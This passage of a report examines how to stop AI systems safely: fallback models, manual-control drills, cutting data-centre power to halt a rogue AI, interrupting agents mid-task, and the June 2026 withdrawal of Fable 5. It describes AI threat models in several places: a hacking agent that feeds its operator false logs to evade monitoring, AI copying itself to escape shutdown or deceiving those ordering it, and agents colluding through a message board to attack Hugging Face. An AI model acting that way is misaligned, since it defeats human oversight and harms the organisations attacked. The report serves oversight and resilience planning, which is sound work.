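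The other weakness is that a service can stop even when the controls for its equipment are intact. CleanTechnica recounts that hackers who attacked the Colonial Pipeline in the United States reached its billing system but not its pumps, yet fuel stopped flowing to the East Coast. An AI that only schedules deliveries or approves work might be just as hard to do without, even though it doesn't control the pipeline itself.

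### Keeping a weaker model in reserve

Regulators could require AI providers to keep an older, weaker and better-understood model ready for critical customers, much as hospitals must have backup power. Suppose a provider learns that its newest model is helping to prepare cyberattacks while also guarding a company's network. The provider would switch the company to the older model, with instructions adapted to that model, and bring in human security staff to make up for its weaknesses. The provider and the company would have tested this switch beforehand. Once the provider had found and fixed the fault, it would switch the company back.

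Switching to a fallback model is already possible in some settings. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. Replacing a model in the middle of an industrial process is much harder than redirecting a chat user's question, because the older model may be unable to use the newer one's tools or may respond too slowly.

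The provider has to pay for reserve computers that are mostly idle, and customers have to keep testing their systems with a model they would rather not use. If every customer switches to the reserve at once, and it has a fifth of the main model's capacity, it can serve only a fifth of the requests. The provider would need a priority list, agreed in advance, that puts waterworks ahead of people drafting emails.

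The most serious threat to this arrangement is a fault that affects both models. They may share training data, a data centre or a stolen password. Suppose the reserve fails once in a hundred ordinary tests, but one in ten of the faults that would make people halt the main model also disables the reserve. The chance that the reserve fails when needed is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%. Testing it by itself would make it look about ten times more reliable than it is. A model from another company, or a conventional program, would share fewer faults with the main model but cost more to integrate.

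A weaker model isn't necessarily a trustworthy one either. It may be less able to plan an attack and also worse at noticing one.

### Proving that people can run the plant

Many organisations say that staff could take over if the AI stopped. They could test this by running without it for 72 hours under realistic pressure. They would also need clear conditions for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable control or an operator's judgement that something is wrong. The console operator would have the authority to switch it off without waiting for the AI team, and a shift supervisor would decide how long to leave it off. The plant would also set a target for the crew, such as stabilising the unit within 30 minutes.

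A discussion exercise can reveal problems before anyone touches the plant. On a distillation column, for example, turning off the AI might remove the display that summarises the safety margins and bring back hundreds of alarms that the AI had been filtering. Newer operators might never have chosen a set-point themselves. A team that expected to stabilise the column within half an hour might need much longer just to work out what normal operation looks like.

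The Iberian restart is evidence for testing black-start plans. Spain had such plans, but the attempts failed in six regions. Better preparation might not have prevented every failure, but a test might have found the units that were hard to start and the phones that stopped working.

Drills take staff time and reduce efficiency, and drills on live equipment carry some of the risk of any change of controller. Plants can drill on a simulator or on a quiet day, but a crew that copes then may still struggle during a storm or a cyberattack. Skills also fade between drills, and if a plant has five crews and runs a one-shift drill every three months, each crew drills only once every 15 months. Grid operators are further behind, because Europe has no common requirement for them to train on simulators or be certified, according to EPRI.

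Some tasks must be done faster than people can do them, however much they practice. Operators could not have switched Spain's shunt reactors quickly enough in the last seconds before the blackout, and the panel wants automatic equipment to do it. A drill can show that a crew can run a grid for three days, but in a real emergency the crew can do that only if automatic equipment keeps the grid running for the first minute.

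The exercise would include bringing the AI back. The staff would first find the cause of the problem, then let the AI make recommendations while people continued to control the plant. They would return control to it only after comparing its choices with their own for a while. This would also give the crew more practice, but it would delay the return to full efficiency.

### Returning to ordinary automation

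CISA and the other agencies recommend a less ambitious fallback. In their guidance, they ask operators of critical infrastructure to make sure any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and to consider whether an established technology would do the job before adding AI. The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

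For a grid or waterworks, conventional automation is probably the best first fallback. It acts within fractions of a second, engineers understand how it fails, and it shares little with a machine-learning model except sensors and power. The main drawback is having to maintain two control systems for the same plant. Engineers have to update the conventional one whenever the equipment changes, even if it hasn't run the plant for years.

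The fallback controller may also be unable to handle the conditions the AI leaves behind. Companies often use AI to run equipment closer to its limits, where a simpler controller might be unstable. A plant could reduce this risk by keeping the AI within a range the fallback can handle, but it would lose some of the gains that justified using the AI. Bad sensor readings are harder to guard against because they affect both controllers. The agencies suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including separate temperature and vibration sensors and their own senses.

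Like Bainbridge, the agencies warn that staff may lose their manual skills, and they recommend training and clear procedures. They also advise reverting to older controls, but their guidance is voluntary and sets no deadline for the switch and no minimum time the plant must then keep running. A company could nominally follow it by keeping a manual mode that nobody has used since the AI was installed.

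A plant's operator may not get to decide when to revert. Some industrial devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work, so a supplier that halts its model could disable a function in thousands of plants that had no reason to stop using it. The agencies advise operators to ask whether such products can run on site without the supplier's cloud, and to negotiate contracts that let the operator decide when to turn AI features on or off. A contract can prevent a supplier from switching off a feature for its own convenience, but if a government orders the cloud model to stop or its data centre loses power, only equipment that can work without the model will keep running.

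## Cutting the power to data centres

When a data centre goes down, everything that relies on its models loses access to them. Some people nevertheless regard cutting its power as a last resort for stopping an AI that has escaped its developer's control. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American authorities could do this in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly within the law, and that backup generators might keep the AI running even if officials did cut it.

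Cutting off many sites at once would also disturb the electricity grid. An accident in Virginia in July 2026 gives an idea of how much. Data centres there suddenly stopped drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) from the grid, while their computers kept running.

### Why cutting the power comes last

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI as a ladder of six steps.

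| Step | Action | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
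| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't respond or no longer controls its own systems |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | One connection stays open, or the legal authority is unclear |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

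Disconnecting the site is the last resort because it is the most disruptive and least precise step. A utility's breaker cuts off a whole building, including any computers unrelated to the AI. Officials would consider it only if the developer was unwilling or unable to act, if the AI had compromised the systems for stopping it, or if people couldn't agree quickly enough that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause all of these failures at once, for example by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown.

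Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. The most capable systems run on many machines at once, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) concludes that there is no single point at which to shut them off.

If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic legal route would be a court order. That could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). The federal government has emergency powers over the grid, but its recent orders affecting data centres concern moving them from the grid to backup power, which leaves the computers on. Dajewski's *July Hot Weather Operations* (2026) reports that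 a federal order covered the emergency use of backup generators at large customers during hot weather in July 2026. An order in October allowed large customers to be directed to backup power, according to Combs's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026).

### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

At 07:56 that morning, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it. Badly tightened bolts had apparently made the sleeve overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion Energy, the local utility.

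The line's protection worked as designed and cleared the fault within about a twentieth of a second. Automatic equipment then tried several times to reconnect the line, in case the fault had been temporary, but each attempt failed. At 07:56:33, 24 seconds after the line first opened, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. Data centres drawing another 1,099 MW switched at 07:57:40. The two groups add up to slightly more than PJM's total of about 3,800 MW, perhaps because some of the first group had already returned to grid power.

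PJM attributes the second wave of disconnections to the first. When the first data centres disconnected, the voltage rose, and others disconnected to protect themselves from it. The second wave also came ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so that attempt may have contributed.

Demand across PJM's territory fell by 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. In Dominion's area it fell by 22%. The grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM told power stations to generate less and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30. Automatic equipment and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitors, which raise it, and connecting reactors, which lower it. The data centres were back on the grid within half an hour, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

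Very little happened inside the data centres. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, a data-centre power engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that when the voltage dips, batteries take over in a fraction of a second, generators receive a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". The accident was a discouraging test of step 6, because it cut grid power to far more computing capacity than any one AI agent is likely to need, and the computers kept running.

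### The smaller event of July 2024

Two years earlier, a failed lightning arrester on another 230-kilovolt line had a similar effect. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes six faults in 82 seconds, which occurred as automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line. During each fault, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

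*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid, from around 60 separate connections of 2 to 85 MW each. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, and the voltage peaked at 7% above nominal.

Most of the lost demand, about 1,260 MW, dropped off the grid at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours. Some data centres protect their computers from an unreliable supply by switching to backup power after three dips in a minute, and they stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. But utilities routinely try to reconnect a faulty line several times, so one broken line can produce enough dips to disconnect many data centres at once. As in the Iberian blackout, each site protected its own equipment but created a problem for the grid.

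### Why losing customers endangers a grid

A sudden loss of customers leaves a grid with too much power, so frequency and voltage rise. Automatic controls reduce the power stations' output, but a station already running at its minimum can't go lower without shutting down. If the frequency or voltage goes too high, generators disconnect, and the surplus can turn into a shortage.

Neighbouring grids absorbed most of the surplus at first in July 2026, as PJM's exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW within half a minute. Smaller grids have less help from neighbours. Texas has a largely separate grid, and its operator, ERCOT (2024), found that repeated losses of a single large industrial customer had pushed the frequency as high as about 60.11 Hz. That is higher than in Virginia, although the customer presumably used much less than the 3,800 MW lost there.

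### What a 10,000 MW cut might do

To cut 10,000 MW of data centres off PJM's grid at once, the authorities would have to disconnect far more than Dominion's two main clusters in Northern Virginia, which have drawn at most about 4,250 and 2,190 MW.

The simplest estimate assumes that the frequency rises in proportion to the lost demand. If it was exactly 60 Hz just before the fault in 2026, it rose by 0.092 Hz for 3,800 MW. For 10,000 MW, the rise would be

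0.092 × 10,000 ÷ 3,800 = 0.24 Hz

and the frequency would peak at about 60.24 Hz. A starting frequency 0.02 Hz above or below 60 would change this estimate by about 0.05 Hz.

PJM recorded the peak at 07:56, but Dominion logged the second wave more than a minute later, so the first 2,970 MW alone may have caused the peak. In that case, the estimate for 10,000 MW becomes 60.31 Hz. Scaling up the 2024 event in the same way also gives 60.31 Hz.

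These figures are below the level at which generators should disconnect. In the eastern United States, under NERC's protection standard, conventional generators generally may not trip on high frequency below 60.5 Hz, and may trip immediately only at 61.8 Hz or above. On a linear estimate, reaching 60.5 Hz would take a sudden loss of roughly 16,000 to 21,000 MW of demand.

But a linear estimate could easily be too optimistic. It assumes that power stations can reduce their output in proportion, which they may not be able to do on a mild night when many are already near their minimum. Ten thousand megawatts was 10% of PJM's demand on the morning of the accident, but only about 6% of its peak a week earlier. The estimate also assumes that the lines to neighbouring grids can carry the surplus. Scaled up from 2026, exports would have to jump by about 8,400 MW in half a minute.

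Voltage is the bigger concern, because it depends on where the lost demand was. In 2026 the loss of the first 2,970 MW of demand apparently raised voltage enough to disconnect another 1,099 MW. A cut more than three times as large could cause further losses of demand and perhaps disconnect power stations, as high voltage did in Spain, while the frequency was still well within limits. Planners couldn't rule that out by scaling up one number and would have to simulate the particular sites and lines.

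However, the danger comes from the size of the cut. Disconnecting one 85 MW site would raise the frequency by two or three thousandths of a hertz. If officials know which building an AI is in, they can disconnect it without endangering the grid as a whole.

### What NERC asked the industry to do

On 4 May 2026, eleven weeks before the accident, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about data centres and cryptocurrency mines. It was the third such alert NERC had ever issued, according to its *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) explains that large customers had reduced their demand within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

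NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions", several of which would also help anyone planning a deliberate shutdown. Grid planners should find out how fast each data centre can raise or lower its demand, when it switches to backup power and when it returns to grid power. They should also work out which combined losses the grid can't withstand. Grid operators should set up direct communication with data centres and send them instructions to prevent emergencies.

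Despite their name, the essential actions are voluntary, and grid companies face no penalty for leaving them undone. The companies did have to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August by answering 33 questions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC sent the alert to grid companies and planners because its standards did not yet apply to data centres.

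On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory rules by the end of 2026, and in November NERC and PJM each sent the commission proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In August, PJM expected the first set to omit the most relevant requirement, which is how large a dip or rise in voltage a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects. PJM expected that requirement to follow in 2027.

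These rules will make data centres less likely to leave the grid by accident, but they won't give anyone the power to switch off the computers inside.

### A sudden cut or a staged one

To stop the computers, somebody has to cut off the backup supply as well as the grid connection. Data centres often store at least a day's fuel for their generators. Staff could switch off both supplies together, or reduce the computing load in stages and then disconnect the power.

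| | Grid supply cut, backup works | Grid and backup cut together | Staged reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI stops | When the fuel runs out or somebody stops the generators | At once | After minutes or hours, depending on the order of the steps |
| Effect of a very large cut on the grid | Sudden surplus | Sudden surplus | Power stations have time to adjust |
| Cooling | Has to restart on backup power | Stops together with the computers | Runs until the computers are off |
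| Evidence in the computers' memory | Survives, but the AI may alter it | Lost | Staff can copy it first |

A data centre is much easier to shut down safely than a reactor, because chips stop producing heat almost as soon as they lose power. The risk to the equipment comes from a partial stop, in which the computers stay on and the cooling fails. Suppose a rack of AI chips draws 120 kilowatts, and its share of the cooling system holds 200 litres of water. If the pumps keep running but nothing removes heat from the water, it warms by about 20 degrees Celsius in two minutes and 20 seconds. The chips would normally slow down or switch themselves off before the heat destroyed them, but the cooling should still be among the last things switched off in a staged shutdown.

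Cutting both supplies is the fastest method, but it destroys whatever the computers hold only in working memory. That may include the AI's current instructions, the programs it has started, and the passwords it is using. Files on disk survive, although some may be incomplete. Encrypted disks may be unreadable if the only copy of the key was in memory. Investigators searching for other copies of the AI could lose their best leads.

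In a staged shutdown, staff would first cut the AI's network connections, then copy its memory, move other customers' work to another site and turn off the machines in groups. Power stations would need time to reduce their output to match. In July 2026, PJM dealt with 3,800 MW in nine minutes, or about 420 MW a minute. At that rate, 10,000 MW would take about 24 minutes, if enough power stations could make the reduction.

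Operators could halt the AI at the start of those 24 minutes and keep the machines busy with meaningless calculations, so that power demand still falls gradually. This relies on software the AI may have tampered with. Large resistors, which some sites use to test their generators, could draw the power instead, but few sites are likely to have enough of them to replace their whole load.

A staged shutdown also gives the AI advance warning. If it can read the operators' messages or control the building's equipment, it could use the time to delete files or move to other computers. The people and systems carrying out the shutdown therefore have to be out of its reach, just as a chemical plant's safety system has its own sensors and valves.

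Restarting the data centres also requires a plan. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC warned that large amounts of demand returning without coordination could disturb the grid again, and it asked operators to agree on how fast data centres may reconnect. After a deliberate 10,000 MW cut, operators would need to reconnect sites in groups, once investigators had established that each site was clean.

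### Which threats leave time for a staged shutdown

Colgan and colleagues justify a power cut with an example that develops slowly. A medium-sized company adapts a licensed model into an agent for commercial hacking and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

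A half-hour orderly shutdown would lengthen a three-week attack by about 0.1%. It would also give investigators a chance to copy the agent's memory, which could be especially valuable here because the logs are false and nobody has a full list of the accounts the agent created. A sudden power cut wouldn't endanger the grid, since the agent runs at a single site, but it could destroy that evidence and stop the work of every other company in the building. There is usually also time for an orderly shutdown when developers find that a training run is unsafe, as long as the model has no outside connections.

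Operators have less time if an agent is already disabling a hospital's systems. Even then, successfully cutting the agent's network connections would end the attack, and the computers could be turned off in stages afterwards. If some connections at a data centre stay open, suddenly cutting both of its power supplies is probably worth the lost evidence.

At the other extreme, an agent may be able to copy itself to new computers faster than people can find it and order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is then unlikely to work, and doing it suddenly wouldn't help much.

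That leaves few situations in which a sudden cut of thousands of megawatts would be the best choice. The AI would have to be running at many known sites and doing serious harm every minute, with network connections that nobody could close and no way to move elsewhere. The authorities would also have to disable the backup generators at every site. If they opened only the grid breakers and the sudden drop in demand caused a blackout, homes for miles around would lose power while the AI kept running on diesel.

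## Software agents stopped mid-task, and a model withdrawn overnight

Stopping a software agent is often harmless, because software holds no heat or pressure. But an agent stopped partway through a job can leave records and accounts in a state nobody intended, and it may have been the only thing tracking the job's progress. Cutting the power to its computers also does not recall the emails it has sent or reverse the payments it has made.

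When a company withdraws a model, every agent that relies on it stops at about the same time. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from all its customers within hours. The withdrawal caused little documented harm, probably because the models were three days old and most customers could go back to older models.

### What a halted agent leaves behind

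An agent combines an AI model with an ordinary program. The model only produces text, such as a request to send an email. The program carries out the request, using credentials (passwords and digital keys) that give it access to accounts and services. Perez points out that people can therefore stop an agent by conventional means, such as revoking a credential or closing a connection, no matter what text the model produces.

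Halting the model does not cancel the requests it has already made. If a payment is waiting in a bank's queue, the bank will process it even after the agent stops. The agent may also leave work half finished, such as recording a sale without reducing the stock count. The agent's credentials stay valid until somebody revokes them, so a thief or another copy of the agent could use them. Perez calls the effects an agent has already had on other systems "the blind spot of stop", because halting the agent does not undo them.

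Letting an agent shut itself down can also do damage. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. A stop mechanism outside the agent could check who was giving the order and stop the agent without deleting its files.

### Six places to halt an agent

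Perez identifies six places where people can halt a running agent. Different companies usually control them.

| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| The connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
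| The server running the program | That company or its cloud provider | The model, and the ability to start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with requests to other services already under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Whatever runs on chips that people already have, since export controls cover only buying them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | All outside effects, though the logs needed to trace them may be damaged |

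A provider could block the model's output for one customer, but shutting down the model's servers would affect everyone who uses them. Halting agents at the chips is mostly a proposal so far. Researchers have suggested chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews a digital licence. Perez found no law in force that covers halting an agent at the chips, the power supply or the servers.

Revoking credentials is probably the best first step in stopping most agents, because it works wherever the program is running and blocks requests that other services have not yet accepted. But it doesn't close accounts that nobody knows about. It also prevents the program from cleaning up, for example by cancelling a duplicate order, so whatever does the cleanup needs its own credentials.

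Sometimes only the target of an agent's actions can respond. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It could protect its own systems but had no control over the agents. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had set up a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Perez notes that the channel through which agents communicate is therefore another place to intervene.

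### A database move stopped halfway

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from a company's old database to a new one. It writes each record to the new database, checks it, and deletes it from the old one. After every 500 records it reaches a checkpoint, where it compares the two databases and logs its progress. Someone orders a stop just after the agent writes record 4,217 to the new database.

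| Kind of stop | Only in the old database | Only in the new database | In both | What restarting requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 5,783 | 4,216 | 1 | Staff work out where the agent stopped |
| Pause with its state saved | 5,783 | 4,216 | 1 | Staff check that nothing has changed, and the agent continues from the same step |
| At the next checkpoint | 5,500 | 4,500 | 0 | The agent continues from record 4,501 |

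The duplicate left by an abrupt stop is easy to fix. The bigger problem is that 4,216 customers are missing from the old database, which the company's billing program may still be using. If the agent had been deleting each record before writing the new copy, record 4,217 could have existed only in the agent's memory and been lost when the agent stopped. A careless restart could also add the same customer twice. Engineers prevent this by making steps idempotent, so that repeating a step has no further effect. For example, "set record 4,217 to these values" is idempotent, but "add this customer" is not.

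Saving the agent's state preserves its place in the job, its plan and any unfinished request, but that state can go out of date. If someone updates a customer's address in the old database while a migration is paused, the agent may delete the only correct copy when it resumes. The saved state may also contain the reason people stopped the agent, such as a malicious instruction it read in a document.

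Waiting for the checkpoint avoids duplicates and leaves an accurate log. At five records a second, the remaining 283 records take about a minute, but if the agent is corrupting records, it will corrupt 283 more in that time. Suppose that cleaning up after an abrupt stop takes two hours and repairing a corrupted record takes five minutes. Repairing 283 records would take almost 24 hours, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent is corrupting them is below about 8%. The chance is probably that low if the stop is for routine maintenance. If somebody ordered the stop because the records looked wrong, the agent should stop at once.

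Early warning could make it easier to stop an agent at a checkpoint. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. An agent could reach a checkpoint three steps away with that much warning, but not one 283 records away.

All three kinds of stop leave the customers' records split between two databases. The company could avoid this by having the agent copy all the records while the old database stays complete and in use. Staff would then switch the company's programs to the new database in one step and delete the old records weeks later. The agent would have to copy any changes customers made in the meantime, but an abrupt stop before the switch would do almost no harm.

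### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases can protect a group of changes from an abrupt stop by treating them as an atomic transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. The database typically writes the changes to a log on disk, then adds a mark that commits it to making them. When it restarts after a power failure, it reads the log, completes the changes that have the mark and discards the others. A transfer between two accounts at the same bank therefore can't take money from one without adding it to the other.

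Changing two separate databases together requires a coordinator. In a method called two-phase commit, the coordinator first checks whether each database can make its change. Each database saves the change, locks the affected records and confirms that it will go ahead if instructed. Once both have confirmed, the coordinator instructs them to finish. If somebody halts the coordinator between the confirmations and the final instruction, the records can stay locked until it returns, because neither database has access to the instruction sent to the other. An agent that people may need to halt is therefore a poor choice of coordinator.

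Transactions suit short jobs. A transaction that lasts for hours would lock records other people need, and outside services such as airlines usually won't take part in it. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long job into a "saga", a series of short transactions, each with a compensating action that reverses its effect. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but stops before renting a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

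These cancellations have to happen after the agent stops, so something other than the agent must keep a list of the completed steps and have the credentials to reverse them. If the same switch turns off both, the flight and hotel stay booked.

A compensating action, such as cancelling a flight booking, also can't restore the world to exactly how it was. The airline may charge a fee, and another traveller may have gone without the seat. Once another company's server has accepted an email, the sender can usually only send a correction, and the recipient may already have acted on the original. If an agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 and the price falls to $48 before anyone notices, the seller has no duty to take them back, so selling them loses $2,000 plus fees.

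The practical defence is to delay irreversible actions. A program can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, leave a purchase until every earlier step has succeeded, or require a person to approve it. This gives people time to stop a mistake, but it slows the agent, and a trade that makes sense now may be wrong in ten minutes.

### Guidance and tools for interrupted agents

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023), by Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal, Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that users should always be able to shut an agent down gracefully, either completely or for one kind of action, such as using financial accounts. Its example of a difficult case is an agent stopped while arranging a meeting for five people, after sending only two invitations. The paper suggests preparing a fallback in advance, such as a message telling the two people that the scheduling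 has stopped. In saga terms, that message is a compensating action. It can't unsend the invitations, but it may stop the two people from turning up for a meeting that won't take place.

An international standard from the same year, ISO/IEC 42001, recommends a plan for rolling a system back, though only as guidance. Perez cites a 2025 survey of agent security that found many agents in use still lacked rollback or transactional safeguards. A review of 30 agents found no public information on 135 of 240 safety-related items, so customers often can't tell what state a stop would leave the system in.

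Coding agents offer some of the clearest examples of rollback because they work mostly on files, which a computer can copy. Anthropic added checkpoints to its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. They saved the code before each change so that a user could go back, but did not cover files the agent changed by running system commands. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, can save an agent's state and wait for a person's decision. When the agent resumes, it repeats the interrupted step from the beginning, so LangGraph's documentation advises developers to make anything the step does before the pause safe to repeat. In *SagaLLM* (2025), Edward Chang and Longling Geng applied the saga pattern to groups of AI agents.

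Few published measurements show how cleanly agents stop. A useful test would be to halt agents at random moments in realistic jobs, then count the lost or duplicated records and the hours people needed to repair them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, could encourage such work. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026).

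### Nine hours on 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Two days later, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

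The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from both models. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei realised the order would take the models offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him this was the goal.

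The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59. Anthropic therefore took about four hours and 40 minutes from the written order, or about nine hours from the telephone call, to withdraw the model. Willison had read the company's announcement by 9:01 p.m., so customers following the news had about an hour's notice.

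This halted the model but not the program of an agent in the middle of a job. Any changes the agent had made stayed in place, but its next request to the model failed. Users got an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. A program that could switch automatically might have continued after a short delay, while others would have stopped wherever they were.

### What customers used instead

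Anthropic left all its other models running. The software platform GitHub removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant the same day and told customers that other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, remained available (GitHub, 2026).

The software company Cosmic says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8, and that they stayed there after Fable 5 returned unless customers switched them back. The agents run on a schedule, and if a model fails during a run, the system logs the failure and skips that run while the customer's website stays up. Cosmic is describing its own product, but the design makes sense for work that can wait until the next run.

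Five days after the withdrawal, an unrelated fault at GitHub made most of Copilot's most advanced chat models unavailable for about 70 minutes. Customers could choose one of the remaining models, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026), as they could after the withdrawal. For many users, the withdrawal seems to have been much like an ordinary service fault, although it lasted far longer.

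Cyber-defenders had more to lose. About 200 organisations had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and some kept it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that only the security company Dragos and the network supplier Cisco officially confirmed this. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea had also said they had access to Mythos, according to Axios.

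### How much harm the withdrawal did

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a cyberattack, an outage or a specific business loss to the withdrawal, but this is only weak evidence that no harm occurred. A company would rarely announce that it had spent an evening repairing a half-finished coding job, and a security flaw that a defender missed in June might not be discovered for years.

Security specialists predicted that the suspension would cause harm. SC Media reports that 126 people, including at least 26 current or former heads of security, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that defenders needed such models to find flaws before attackers did. Edgard Capdevielle, the chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, said the suspension "weakens defenses". But the signatories also described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding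 and exploiting flaws. If other models were nearly as good, defenders lost less by switching to them. Zack Korman, a co-founder of another security company, called the letter contradictory and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

Figures from the month before the withdrawal suggest that the main bottleneck was patching flaws rather than finding them. In six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Risky Business. They had confirmed more than 1,500 critical ones, but developers had patched fewer than 100 of those. Defenders could presumably have worked on that backlog for two or three weeks without finding anything new.

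However, partners also used Mythos Preview to write patches, check software before release and detect attacks, according to TechInformed, so losing the model could have slowed repairs too. The delay would matter most if attackers had comparable tools, since Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within hours instead of weeks.

The effects on Anthropic are a little easier to estimate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, raised its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic from about $627 billion during the ban to about $720 billion after it, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering warned that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business. Neither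 the valuations nor the warning measures what happened to Anthropic's customers.

### The conditions for switching the models back on

The order started a negotiation over what Anthropic had to fix. A US official told Axios that the company sent engineers to Washington to show it had already solved the problem. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more, and the agencies approved them one by one.

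The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also diverts harmless coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 more often, so some customers got back a model that was less useful for their work than the one they had lost. Anthropic adds that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account unless the agencies objected only to the one technique.

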